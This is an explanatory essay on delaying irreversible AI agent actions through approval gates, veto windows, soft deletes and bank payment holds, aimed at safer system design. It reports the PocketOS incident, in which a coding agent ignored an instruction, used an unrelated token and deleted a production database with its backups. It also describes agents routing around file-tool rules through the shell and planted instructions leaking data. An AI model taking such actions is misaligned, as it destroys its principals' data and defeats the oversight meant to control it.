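# Holding queues, timelocks and delayed execution for irreversible actions by AI agents

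## What it means to hold an action before it takes effect

A holding queue is a store of proposed actions that have not yet taken effect, together with the rules for releasing them, refusing them or letting them expire. The most familiar example is the queue used by the "undo send" button in email. Which?'s *How to unsend an email* explains that Gmail lets users choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Gmail waits that long before sending a message, so pressing the button removes an unsent message from the queue rather than reversing a send.

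The same device can stand between an AI agent and the systems it operates. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent acts through tools, which connect it to systems such as files, databases and payment systems. Normally the action happens as soon as the agent calls the tool. With a queue in between, the call is recorded as a held action and has no effect until its release, when the queue allows it to run.

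Database engineers had the core of this idea by 1981. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) called actions that cannot be undone "real", such as a cash dispenser paying out notes. He said a system must put off real actions until the whole transaction commits, meaning that all of its parts will now stand. Until then, the system only records what it is going to do. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to agents built on language models. Their software lets the agent change local files in a shadow copy, and holds messages, network requests and other outward-facing actions in an "effect outbox" until a check of the whole task has succeeded. A holding queue can also require a delay and a reviewer's approval before it releases an action.

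Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its accounts. The company is the agent's principal, meaning that the agent acts on its behalf and normally follows its instructions. The agent proposes to delete a database of old customer records, which costs money to store and which no current process appears to use. It also proposes to freeze all payments to a supplier that it suspects of fraud. The agent may be wrong about either, but the effects of waiting differ. Holding the deletion for a month adds a month of storage costs, whereas holding the freeze lets the supplier keep collecting money if it really is committing fraud.

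### Actions that nobody can fully undo

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Many actions are only partly irreversible, and identifying the irreversible part takes some care.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Deleting a database can meet all three conditions if a complete copy exists and the company can load it.

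An email to an outsider fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. Inside an organisation, the sender's side controls the mailboxes and can remove a message, but it can't remove what a reader has learned from it. Microsoft now lets its business customers recall messages that recipients have already read. According to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for message recall feature in Exchange Online*, these readers could be confused when the message vanished, so administrators can now have the system send them a notice. Gray's own illustration was Theseus, whose string let him retrace his steps out of the Labyrinth but did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

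Restoring from a copy can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. A first edit represented an agent's mistake, a second writer then changed the file, and a recovery procedure restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more careful procedure, which merged the versions, removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. A company that restores its customer database three weeks after deleting it will have the same problem if staff have started a replacement.

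When an action can't be undone exactly, a second action may still compensate for it. Gray's example is an extra payment to someone the system has underpaid. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) includes the cost of compensation in its definition of reversibility. For example, a shopping agent can take an item out of a cart at little cost, but reversing a placed order may require an expensive return.

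The accounts agent's freeze may cause lasting harm, even though it looks like the milder of the agent's two proposals because a clerk can lift it in a minute. An honest supplier that goes unpaid for three weeks may miss its own payroll or stop deliveries, and lifting the freeze repairs neither. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of consequences, with the example that reverting a local file does not retract a release. Similarly, before a user rolls anything back, the interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) marks the effects that the software cannot repair, so that nobody mistakes a partial undo for a full one.

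### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when somebody can still stop or undo an action. Chen and colleagues use the word "commit" for the moment just past it, when an effect becomes durable or visible outside the system and the system can no longer roll it back automatically. This happens in a single instant for an email and more gradually for a deletion.

Google Cloud says that when a customer deletes a project, the data may first enter a recovery period of up to 30 days. The company then removes the data from its active systems, which generally takes about two months from the request, and lets the backups expire within six months. Only the recovery period is meant for restoring data deleted by accident, while the backups are for Google's own disaster recovery. Google may also destroy the encryption keys early, which makes the remaining copies unreadable long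 before they are overwritten.

The point of no return comes even earlier when recovery takes time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a restoration speed of roughly 10 million objects an hour, or about four days for a billion objects. If the recovery period is seven days, the owner of a store that size has about three days to notice the loss. An owner who notices on the sixth day can still start the restoration but will probably not finish it in time.

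### Three arrangements, and what silence does under each

A queue needs a silence rule, which determines what happens to a held action when no reviewer responds in time. Much of the difference between the common arrangements comes from this rule.

Under an approval gate, an action runs only if a reviewer approves it. Approval gates are common in current agent products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both OpenAI's Operator and Amazon's Bedrock Agents ask a user to confirm certain actions before the agent takes them. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents across a company, approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or leaves it on hold.

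A veto window reverses the default, so an action runs after a set time unless someone objects. The reviewer only has to decide whether there is a reason to stop it. British law-making uses both approval and veto. Erskine May's *Time limits* says that a draft affirmative instrument (a piece of secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers from an Act) cannot take effect until Parliament approves it. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House annuls it within a set period, usually 40 days. The Institute for Government says around 75% of secondary legislation follows the negative procedure. Gray's paper includes an example of both rules in the Christian wedding. The ceremony goes on if nobody answers when the minister asks for objections, but it stops if the couple don't answer when he asks whether they agree.

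A soft delete hides data immediately but delays destroying it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, describes marking data as deleted so that only administrative tools can reach it, then destroying it after a delay, commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. The reviewer has to decide whether anybody needs the data back.

Suppose the accounts agent proposes to delete the old customer records, the period is 30 days, and nobody responds.

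| Arrangement | What the reviewer has to decide | Days 1 to 30 | Day 31, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Should this happen? | Records in normal use | Records still in use; the proposal waits or expires |
| Veto window | Is there a reason to stop this? | Records in normal use | The deletion runs and the records are gone |
| Soft delete | Does anybody need this back? | Records hidden but restorable | The system destroys the hidden records |

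If nobody intervenes, a veto window and a soft delete both end in permanent deletion after a month. A soft delete makes the records unavailable immediately, so if a forgotten report draws on them, it fails in the first week and somebody complains. It also disrupts work from the first day if the company needs the records daily. During a veto window everything works normally until day 31, so only someone who reads the queue can catch the mistake. An approval gate protects only against wrongful deletion. If the company has promised to erase former customers' data by a certain date and nobody approves the deletion, the data stays and the company breaks its promise.

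Designers of agent software have extended the act-first pattern well beyond deletion. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that people judge the results of an agent's actions afterwards, with an undo function and limits on the possible damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, called a "soft gate", in which the agent proceeds and the user receives a notice and can undo the action. The guide treats sending an email as recoverable, which seems to conflict with IMDA's list of irreversible actions and with the fact that an undo can't reverse somebody having read the message.

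The freeze most closely resembles another British procedure, the "made affirmative" instrument, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a fixed time. It is not quite a soft delete, because nothing is hidden and later destroyed. A company could stop payments at once and resume them after, say, three days if no one has confirmed the suspicion. If no one responded under an approval gate, the supplier would keep collecting payments indefinitely, while under a veto window it would collect them until the window closed.

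### What the delay buys

A delay gives people time to notice an error, and how much time they need depends on the error. Google reports that people detect or report most account hijackings and data-integrity problems within 60 days, so it sees little case for keeping soft-deleted data longer. It also says that people quickly notice a suddenly empty database, while a gradual loss may take days to come to the right person's attention.

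A delay also gives people time to get missing facts. The accounts agent may have flagged the supplier because its bank details changed, and a phone call to a known number could confirm by the afternoon whether the change is real. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that authorises agents' actions, has a "defer" outcome that suspends an action until a person approves or rejects it, a timeout expires, or new information comes in. If a person approves the action, the software records the approval and evaluates the action again before deciding whether to run it. An action approved on Monday might therefore not run if the facts have changed by Wednesday.

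The people an action affects can also use the delay to respond, even when those in charge have no intention of stopping. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, put its administrators' changes behind a timelock, software that will not run a recorded action until a minimum delay has passed. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) explained in its audit that every change would be public for at least two days before it took effect, so users who distrusted it could withdraw their money.

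This protection depends on the affected people knowing about the held action and being able to do something useful about it. A former customer could ask for a copy of her records before the company deletes them, but not if the only notice appears on a screen in the accounts department. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly requires that a customer not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected. Notice can also help the wrong party. A fraudulent supplier who learns that a freeze is coming has a strong reason to submit more invoices before it starts.

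### What a delay cannot do by itself

If nobody with the power to cancel the deletion reviews it, the company loses the same records on day 31 instead of day 1. A long history without vetoes is weak evidence that anyone is reviewing. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, the House of Commons last annulled an instrument under this procedure in 1979. The lack of annulments since then is equally consistent with members reading the instruments and finding little to object to, or never reading them.

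A queue also can't hold actions that bypass it. If the accounts agent has the password to the customer database, it can delete the records directly, even if its instructions require it to ask first. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through controls in the system itself where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt.

The delay applies equally to right and wrong decisions. OpenZeppelin pointed out that Compound's two-day delay would also apply to honest administrators who had found a critical bug and wanted to shut down part of the service. The developers created a separate role that could pause some functions immediately. The accounts agent's freeze may be the same kind of decision. If the suspicion is correct, a 30-day veto window would let the fraudster collect payments for another 30 days.

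## Choosing which agent actions to hold

Most agent actions need no hold. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made those judgements, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where a developer can often revert an edit. The accounts agent writes to customers and moves money, so its share is probably higher. Even so, most of its actions will be reading invoices and updating entries, and the company only has to identify the minority that need a delay.

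### Three questions about each action

The company can sort the agent's actions by asking the following about each one:

1. If this is a mistake, can the company put things back by itself?
2. How much will the mistake affect before somebody corrects it? This includes money, records and people, and it depends on how soon anyone would notice.
3. Will anyone outside the company have seen the result by then, or relied on it?

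An action should run at once, with a log entry, if the company can reverse it, its effects are small and no outsider sees it. If the company can reverse it but a lot depends on it, it is usually better to act and keep the old state for a while, as a soft delete does. If nobody can reverse it, or if outsiders will see it or rely on it, the system has to hold it before it runs. An urgent protective step such as the supplier freeze needs different treatment, because waiting can itself do the damage.

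Whether to hold a call depends on what it will do, which the tool's name may not reveal. Waghmare and Sufi sort calls by their worst effect into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". A call that matches no rule goes into the strictest class. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against lowering a call's class just because the command looks harmless. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still trigger a function that changes something.

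Here is how six of the accounts agent's actions come out:

| Action | Can the company undo it alone? | What a mistake affects | Who outside sees it or relies on it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders | Nothing to undo | Nothing directly | Nobody | Run at once |
| Move an expense to another category | Yes, from the ledger's history | One entry | Nobody, until the company files its accounts | Run at once; hold after filing |
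| Delete old customer records | Only while a copy exists | Thousands of records | Former customers who ask for their data | Soft delete, with backups kept at least as long |
| Email payment reminders to 400 customers | No | 400 customers | Everyone who opens one | Hold the batch for approval |
| Pay £30,000 to a new bank account | No | £30,000 | The recipient | Hold for approval |
| Freeze payments to a supplier | The freeze, yes; its consequences, no | The supplier's income | The supplier and its staff | Freeze at once; lapse after three days unless someone confirms |

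Calls to the same tool can be handled differently. A £40 payment to a long-standing supplier uses the same function as a £30,000 payment, but the company might let the smaller one run without a hold if it fits within a monthly budget that somebody approved in advance.

An email's classification depends on its content. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A second email can correct the amount on a reminder, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent has sent a customer's bank details to somebody else.

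Sorting actions takes judgement even when the scheme is clear. Waghmare and Sufi built a register of 536 agent tools, and Sufi then re-rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and 67 were stricter. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change, so a company should record these assumptions beside each rating. Some actions have no single right rating. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

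Makers of agent tools often supply their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi found that relying on these labels would have let 20 of 481 tools run without the approval their register required. *L3M* (2026), a design for agent software, instead computes each tool's tier from the kinds of effect it can have. A tool's declaration may rate it as harder to undo than its effects imply, but if it rates the tool as easier to undo, the software will not start.

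### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval.

Both schemes treat most of the accounts agent's actions the same way. The agent can match invoices on its own, but the large payment needs approval. The deletion is less clear. A soft delete makes it reversible for a month, but it affects thousands of records, so it would probably fall in the approval tier under AWS's wording. Approval takes some of a reviewer's time and protects against a mistake that nobody notices within the month. The company might reasonably want both approval and a soft delete for records it could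 never replace.

The tiers don't suit the freeze, which would count as high-risk and have to wait for approval. AWS advises setting a timeout that passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a "safe default", but when fraud is suspected, it isn't obvious whether that default should be to pay or to freeze. The tiers also don't separately test whether an action affects outsiders. A routine email to one customer could pass as medium-risk and go out with a notice to an operator, who could not recall it.

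AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where a policy can stop a call before it runs. This is much stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt, but it only works for calls that go through the gateway.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

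The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, which works like a password for software that sends commands to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

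The agent sent one command, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so the command deleted them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could access was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

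When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But the agent also quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so it had received the instruction and made the deletion anyway.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway eventually restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the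 agent's command had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on the dashboard.

The deletion should still count as irreversible, despite the later recovery. PocketOS could not restore the data itself and didn't know that anyone could, and the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers. When a company sorts its agent's actions by reversibility, it should count only the recoveries that it can carry out alone or that its supplier has promised.

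The PocketOS case followed a similar one from July 2025, in which the coding service Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. The Information later reported that Rubrik, which sells data-recovery tools, was testing what amounted to an "undo" button for agents.

### A delay on one route and none on another

Railway already had a delay that would have prevented the loss. Deleting a volume was final until August 2025, when Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period for customers who deleted one (*Changelog #0252*, 2025).

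Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, described how the delay works when a customer deletes a volume on the dashboard:

1. The software checks that the user has access. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication, if the account has it.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
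3. It waits until either someone cancels or the 48 hours run out.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise, it starts a separate process that detaches the volume from the customer's services, destroys the data on the host machine and tidies up the records.

If the process fails, the software clears the deletion time and reports the error, so a fault should leave the data in place. However, after the access checks and before scheduling anything, the code published with the post checks whether the request specifies delayed deletion and identifies both the user and the change. If anything is missing, it deletes the volume immediately. It would be safer to hold requests with missing information by default.

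The agent's command went through what Cooper called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point in Railway's API that had no delay. The lack of a delay had already hurt another customer eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes having two conflicting volumes and deleting the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions on the dashboard, and that the API's documentation warned that deletion was permanent. The warning was accurate, but neither the customer, who was in a hurry, nor the agent acted on it.

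After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour soft delete to the API (*Changelog #0288*) and also delayed the deletion of backups. The second change matters as much as the first, because a grace period does little good if the same command destroys the copy needed for the restoration.

Crane also complained that every Railway token gave full control. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already create tokens limited to a single project, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear, and he said the company would look at it again. A narrower token might have stopped this agent, but it would not have helped antjanlaban, who was allowed to delete a volume and chose the wrong one.

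### Put the hold where the effect happens

The hold should be placed at the step that causes the effect, so that every route to the effect passes through it. At Railway, this is the step that destroys the data on the host machine. A delay there applies to a click on the dashboard, a script and an agent with a borrowed token, while a delay built into the dashboard covers only actions taken there.

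Evidence from coding agents supports the same rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them; the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Agent products often put rules on their built-in tools for reading, writing and deleting files. In 77 reports, these rules did not cover the shell, where an agent can type commands directly. Another 52 involved filters that judge a command by its text. Such a filter can block `rm`, the standard delete command, but let through a line of Python that deletes the same file.

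Refusing one command may even lead the agent to look for another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for alternative paths after a refusal. This is useful when the agent lacks access to a document and finds a public copy, but dangerous when the refusal was meant to protect a database.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that puts every change an agent makes into a staging area, whichever command makes it. The real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes. The agent can inspect and undo its staged changes but can't commit them. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded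 as often as they did without YoloFS (99% of the time) and needed fewer decisions from the user.

Covering every route is hard because several operations can destroy the same data. In May 2026, after Railway's fix, another customer reported accidentally replacing a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The reply on Railway's forum was that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours but a wiped one does not. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A third customer had read about the grace period and expected it to apply when an engineer deleted an entire live environment, but Railway answered that such deletions were final (ebuka101, *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*).

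For the accounts agent, the company should therefore start from the outcome it fears, losing the customer records, and list everything that could cause it. The agent could delete the database, overwrite the records with blanks, wipe the disk, or delete the cloud project that contains them. It could also shorten the recovery period to zero and then delete the records in the ordinary way, so changes to the queue's own settings need a hold as well. The recovery copy must also be out of the agent's reach. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

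The company should check what its suppliers provide, because soft deletes vary a lot. NetApp, which makes data-storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. A volume deleted at six on a Friday evening could be gone by six the next morning, before anyone notices.

### Emails, payments and disclosures

Emails, payments and disclosures can't be soft-deleted, so the company has to hold them before they take effect, at the last point it controls, such as its outgoing mail server or the system that sends instructions to its bank.

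The queue has to cover every way the agent can take an action. The accounts agent might pay a supplier through the accounting software, the bank's website or a company card. If the queue holds only payments from the accounting software, an agent with the card number can bypass the queue. It is usually simpler to store the card number and bank login where only the queue can use them.

Disclosure is the hardest to contain, because an agent can leak information while appearing only to read. For example, it can send a customer's details to a website's owner by including them in the address of a page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested rules for this by replaying recorded agent runs and counting where each rule would have paused the agent. In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instructions had worked and the researchers could identify the harmful action. A rule that paused the agent whenever it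 was about to change something caught 18 of these actions. A second rule also paused outgoing connections to unapproved destinations once the agent had read any data, and it caught all 29. It added only nine pauses over 1,209 ordinary runs.

The result is encouraging, but all 11 extra catches depended on treating web requests as possible leaks. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a pause, and the agent might have tried another way to send the data out.

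YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a secret, such as a password, because a read can't be undone. The accounts agent could work the same way with payroll. It doesn't need anybody's salary to match invoices, so a request to open the payroll file is unusual enough to justify interrupting the user. Holding every outgoing message that might contain a salary would be far more trouble.

### The cost of holding too much

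Holding every action to avoid missing a harmful one would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule that caught all 29 harmful actions also paused the agent 1,904 times in the ordinary runs, or on more than one call in five. Of 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. A rule that paused only severe actions cut the pauses to 1,087 but caught only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

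People stop considering approval requests when they get them often. Users' decisions contributed to 105 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, some of which may be the same cases, the user had approved a request that didn't show what the command would do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file. An approval gate can therefore be switched on and still provide no protection. These reports come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

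In the reports with enough detail to tell, 40% of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had been blocking a reasonable request, and the only way the user found to allow it also allowed all other deletions.

Anthropic found a similar drift in its coding product, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them were probably still watching, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

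The company can cut the number of requests without giving up protection by making more actions restorable. Once the customer database has a reliable soft delete, a reviewer no longer needs to approve routine deletions in advance. The company can also group actions into a single request. Zhai and colleagues suggest restructuring work so that irreversible steps come late. The accounts agent could prepare all 400 reminders, check them against the ledger and submit them as one batch, so that the reviewer sees the complete list and makes one decision.

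Soft deletes don't require a reviewer's attention, but they do cost money, so a company trying to save money may cut them as well. Zalando's *Tale of 'metadpata'* (2024) describes an outage at the online retailer that began with a one-character typo in a configuration file. The tool that read the file could remove infrastructure on a large scale, and the company had earlier sped up its deletions to reduce costs.

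## How banks hold payments they suspect

The accounts agent can pay a long-standing supplier £40 without waiting for anyone. Suppose the supplier's bank details changed last night, after an email that nobody checked. The payment has the same type and size as last month's, so a rule that sorts actions by type and size will let it run. A suspicion-based hold could catch it. This kind of rule lets most actions of a type go ahead and queues only those that show some sign of error or fraud.

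British law sets out how banks may hold payments they suspect. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which came into force on 30 October 2024, deals with authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves. The real customer gives the instruction, so checking their identity doesn't help. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) cites over 230,000 of these scams in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million. About 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, so victims had little time to change their minds.

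### The rule, from instruction to decision

The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts, so it excludes card payments and transfers abroad. Normally, a bank must get the money to the recipient's bank, or refuse the payment, by the end of the business day after it receives the instruction. To take longer, it must establish by that deadline that it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the payment.

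The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks use the power, explained what counts as reasonable grounds in FG24/6, *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank needs a factual basis beyond speculation, though it need not know that a fraud has happened. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, since even customers with steady habits sometimes make one. The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Many firms objected that it would go out of date and push them to delay any payment that matched an item. Others wanted to keep it because it might protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list and left the judgement to each bank.

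The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or somebody else who could help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. The extra time ends at the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the instruction. The government calls this an extra 72 hours, meaning three business days. If the bank's enquiries satisfy it sooner, it must pay at once, and the FCA specifically rules out a policy of waiting until the fourth day. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns any interest due, but the payer can't spend it.

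By the end of the first business day, the bank must also tell the customer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them. The FCA expects enough detail for the customer to understand the risk, including the grounds for suspicion. It also thinks a bank will probably need staff who can answer questions by phone or in a branch. The bank must leave out anything it cannot lawfully reveal, and it should not notify customers whom it comes to suspect of taking part in the fraud.

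Banks may say less because explaining what triggered a check could compromise security. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this as a reason for not giving customers the details they would like, in a complaint about a payment that Santander delayed, though that delay may not have involved this power. A bank can probably inform the customer and protect its security by naming the danger ("another customer has reported this account") without describing how its software found it.

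The bank has to cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. For instance, if a customer's credit card payment arrives late, the bank refunds the card company's late fee. It does not compensate the customer for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

### One payment on a calendar

Suppose the accounts agent receives an email with new bank details for a supplier and proposes a £30,000 payment. The company's reviewer sees a normal-looking invoice and approves it. The bank, which counts Monday to Friday as business days, receives the instruction at 3 p.m. on Thursday 5 November 2026.

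| Day | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 November | The bank's software flags a large payment to a new recipient | Nothing beyond the normal deadline, which is the end of Friday |
| Friday 6 November (business day 1) | The bank learns that another customer has reported the receiving account; it emails the company its reasons and asks for a call | The bank must have its grounds and have told the company by the end of the day |
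| Saturday and Sunday | The payment waits | These days don't count |
| Monday 9 November (business day 2) | The finance manager phones the supplier on a number from an old contract and learns that it never changed its bank | The bank must decide as soon as it has its answer; it refuses the payment |
| Wednesday 11 November (business day 4) | Nothing, as the matter is closed | If still undecided, the bank would have to pay or refuse by the end of the day |

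Because of the weekend, the "72 hours" last five days, from the end of Friday to the end of Wednesday. If the supplier had confirmed the new account on Monday, the bank would have had to make the payment then.

The rule gives the bank a deadline for deciding but no default outcome if nobody at the company replies. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they are still suspicious after four days but have learned nothing new. The FCA answered that the delay does not change the ordinary conditions for refusing a payment.

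A customer may also reply and insist on paying. Firms told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA clarified that the regulations don't prevent a bank from trying to talk the customer out of this. One conversation may not be enough, since victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

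### False alarms, and who pays for them

Holding only suspicious actions affects far fewer actions than holding every action of a given type. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the RPC, the committee that checks the government's impact assessments, gives the Treasury's estimate that 0.04% to 0.24% of payments would trigger a possible fraud alert. The best estimate is 0.12%, or about one payment in 800. By comparison, the rule that caught the most in Waghmare and Sufi's tests paused more than one call in five.

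Even so, most alerts would be false. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) put losses at £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. If scams were as common by number as they are by value, about 116 in every million payments would be scams. Software that flagged 0.12% of payments, or 1,200 in a million, could catch all 116 scams, and about nine in ten of its alerts would still be false. These figures are rough, but they explain why the FCA treats an unusual payment as a reason to make enquiries and not as sufficient grounds for the longer delay.

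UK banks can have a financial reason to hold payments even on very weak evidence of fraud. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims of scams that trick people into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost equally. If a consumer wants to send £30,000, a scam could cost the sending bank £15,000, while a needless delay might cost it £50 in late fees. If a hold always stopped the scam, it would pay for itself whenever the chance of fraud was above one in 300. Staff time and angry customers raise that threshold, but it could still be very low. The requirement that banks have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud protects customers from this incentive.

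Critics say banks already block too much. Payment Expert's *Locked out* (2026) cites a crypto trade body's survey, which found that UK banks blocked or delayed about 40% of cryptocurrency transactions. The trade body has an interest in the result, and the figure covers refusals and delays of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often banks use their power to hold suspect payments.

### The industry's objections and the government's reasons

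Payment companies objected when banks gained this power. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments warned of late fees, damaged credit records and cash-flow problems for businesses. Smaller payment firms also feared that banks would routinely delay transfers to their customers. John Burns, a former regulator, replied that sending money to an authorised fintech firm would not by itself give a bank reasonable grounds for suspicion.

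Delays can also confuse people not involved in the bank's enquiries. When a shopper pays by bank transfer through an app, the merchant may assume the order has failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. Respondents asked the FCA to make banks notify the app's provider, but it did not impose that duty.

The government argued that one business day gave banks too little time to "break the spell" in complicated scams. Romance and investment fraudsters may spend months winning a victim's trust, and the bank has to persuade the victim to doubt them. According to *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, UK Finance and the consumer group Which? supported the change, though Which? wanted its use to be careful and targeted. The government also expected the conditions to stop banks from delaying whole categories of payment. Larger businesses, but not consumers, charities or the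 smallest businesses, can agree with their bank that the power won't apply to them.

The case for exactly three extra days is weaker. The RPC noted that the impact assessment had not discussed other lengths, and the choice of length matters for any queue with a fixed delay.

### No public figures on its use

Two years on, there appear to be no public figures on how often banks use the power or how much fraud it prevents. In June 2026 an MP asked the Treasury how many times banks had used it in 2025 and how many frauds they had interrupted. The minister replied in *Payments* (Blake, 2026) that the Treasury did not collect the data, and gave the same reply to a second question, about the power's effectiveness.

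Banks should have much of the information, because the FCA told them to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether they completed it. But the FCA planned to collect data informally at first and decide on a permanent system later. The RPC had rated the monitoring plan "weak" before the power came into force. Records of completed payments would not show whether the payments were legitimate, since a bank may release a payment because the customer was wrongly reassured.

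National fraud losses can't fill the gap, partly because the measures conflict. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to UK Finance figures that Seers reported for Reuters. They reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, which Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives as a 22% increase on the same period of 2025. Yet Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that comparable scams had fallen by £73 million a year.

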